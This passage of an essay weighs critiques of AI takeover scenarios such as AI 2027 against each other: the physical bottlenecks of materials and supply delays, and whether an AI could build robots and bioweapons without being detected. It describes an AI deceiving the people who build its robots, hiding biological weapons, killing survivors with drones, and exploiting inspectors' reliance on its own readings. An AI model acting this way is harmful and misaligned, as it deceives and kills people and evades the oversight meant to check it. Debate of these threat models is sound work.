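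In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, the physicist and science fiction writer Shahin Kaveh (2026) accepts that machines could become better than the best humans, but thinks extinction scenarios badly underestimate the physical bottlenecks. He complains that they spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI becomes misaligned and then only two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. In *AI 2027*, the AI kills everyone because people are in the way of its plan for "tiling the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels". Kaveh replies that it takes a long time to haul enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation, and that nobody could carry out a coordinated global attack without detection. He also rejects the comparison with chess, because chess players face no such obstacles.

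His point about materials is weaker for robots than for factories and solar panels. A billion robots of 100 kilograms each would weigh 100 million tonnes. That is far less than ships and trains already carry, and far less than the roughly 1.9 billion tonnes of steel the world makes each year. Binder doesn't consider scarce raw materials a hard barrier either. But covering whole prairies with factories and solar panels would take far more material, and even the robots would need motors, chips and batteries, which far fewer factories can make.

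Delays are a more serious problem than weight. George Hotz, a well-known hacker, has some experience of them through his company, comma, which sells a device about as complex as a mobile phone. In *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence* (geohot, 2026), he describes suppliers who send the wrong part, components that fail after 20 minutes, and chips that warp in the oven. A cheap shipment from China takes three weeks by boat, and Claude can't make the boat go faster. Making a chip takes three months, even though people do little of the work.

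An AI could reduce some of these delays by paying for air freight, testing parts before they left the factory, or putting the factories next to each other. The remaining delays limit how short the doubling time can be. A three-week voyage rules out doubling every week but is a minor problem for an economy that doubles every year. Taking three months to make a chip is a serious obstacle to doubling every three months but a manageable one at Binder's rate. So geohot's examples are good evidence against the fastest forecasts and against a machine civilisation that appears overnight, but much weaker evidence against one that takes ten years.

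Kaveh's point about detection also applies to some plans more than others. The robot economy in *AI 2027* isn't secret, because people want it and help to build it. Archer asks who would build enough robots before humans started fighting back. In the scenario, humans build them, believing that the robots are theirs. The AI has to hide only its biological weapons, and after using them it sends drones after the survivors, which is roughly what RAND thought an AI would need to do about communities that isolated themselves.

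Even so, the AI would have to make the weapon, send it around the world and release it before anyone raised the alarm. An AI that relied on human laboratory staff and delivery drivers would again risk making its helpers suspicious. An AI with its own laboratories and robots could avoid that risk, but inspectors, customs officers and public health agencies might still find something wrong. How much protection they offered would depend on whether they could still inspect cargo and read test results themselves, using their own instruments, or relied on the same AI to do it.
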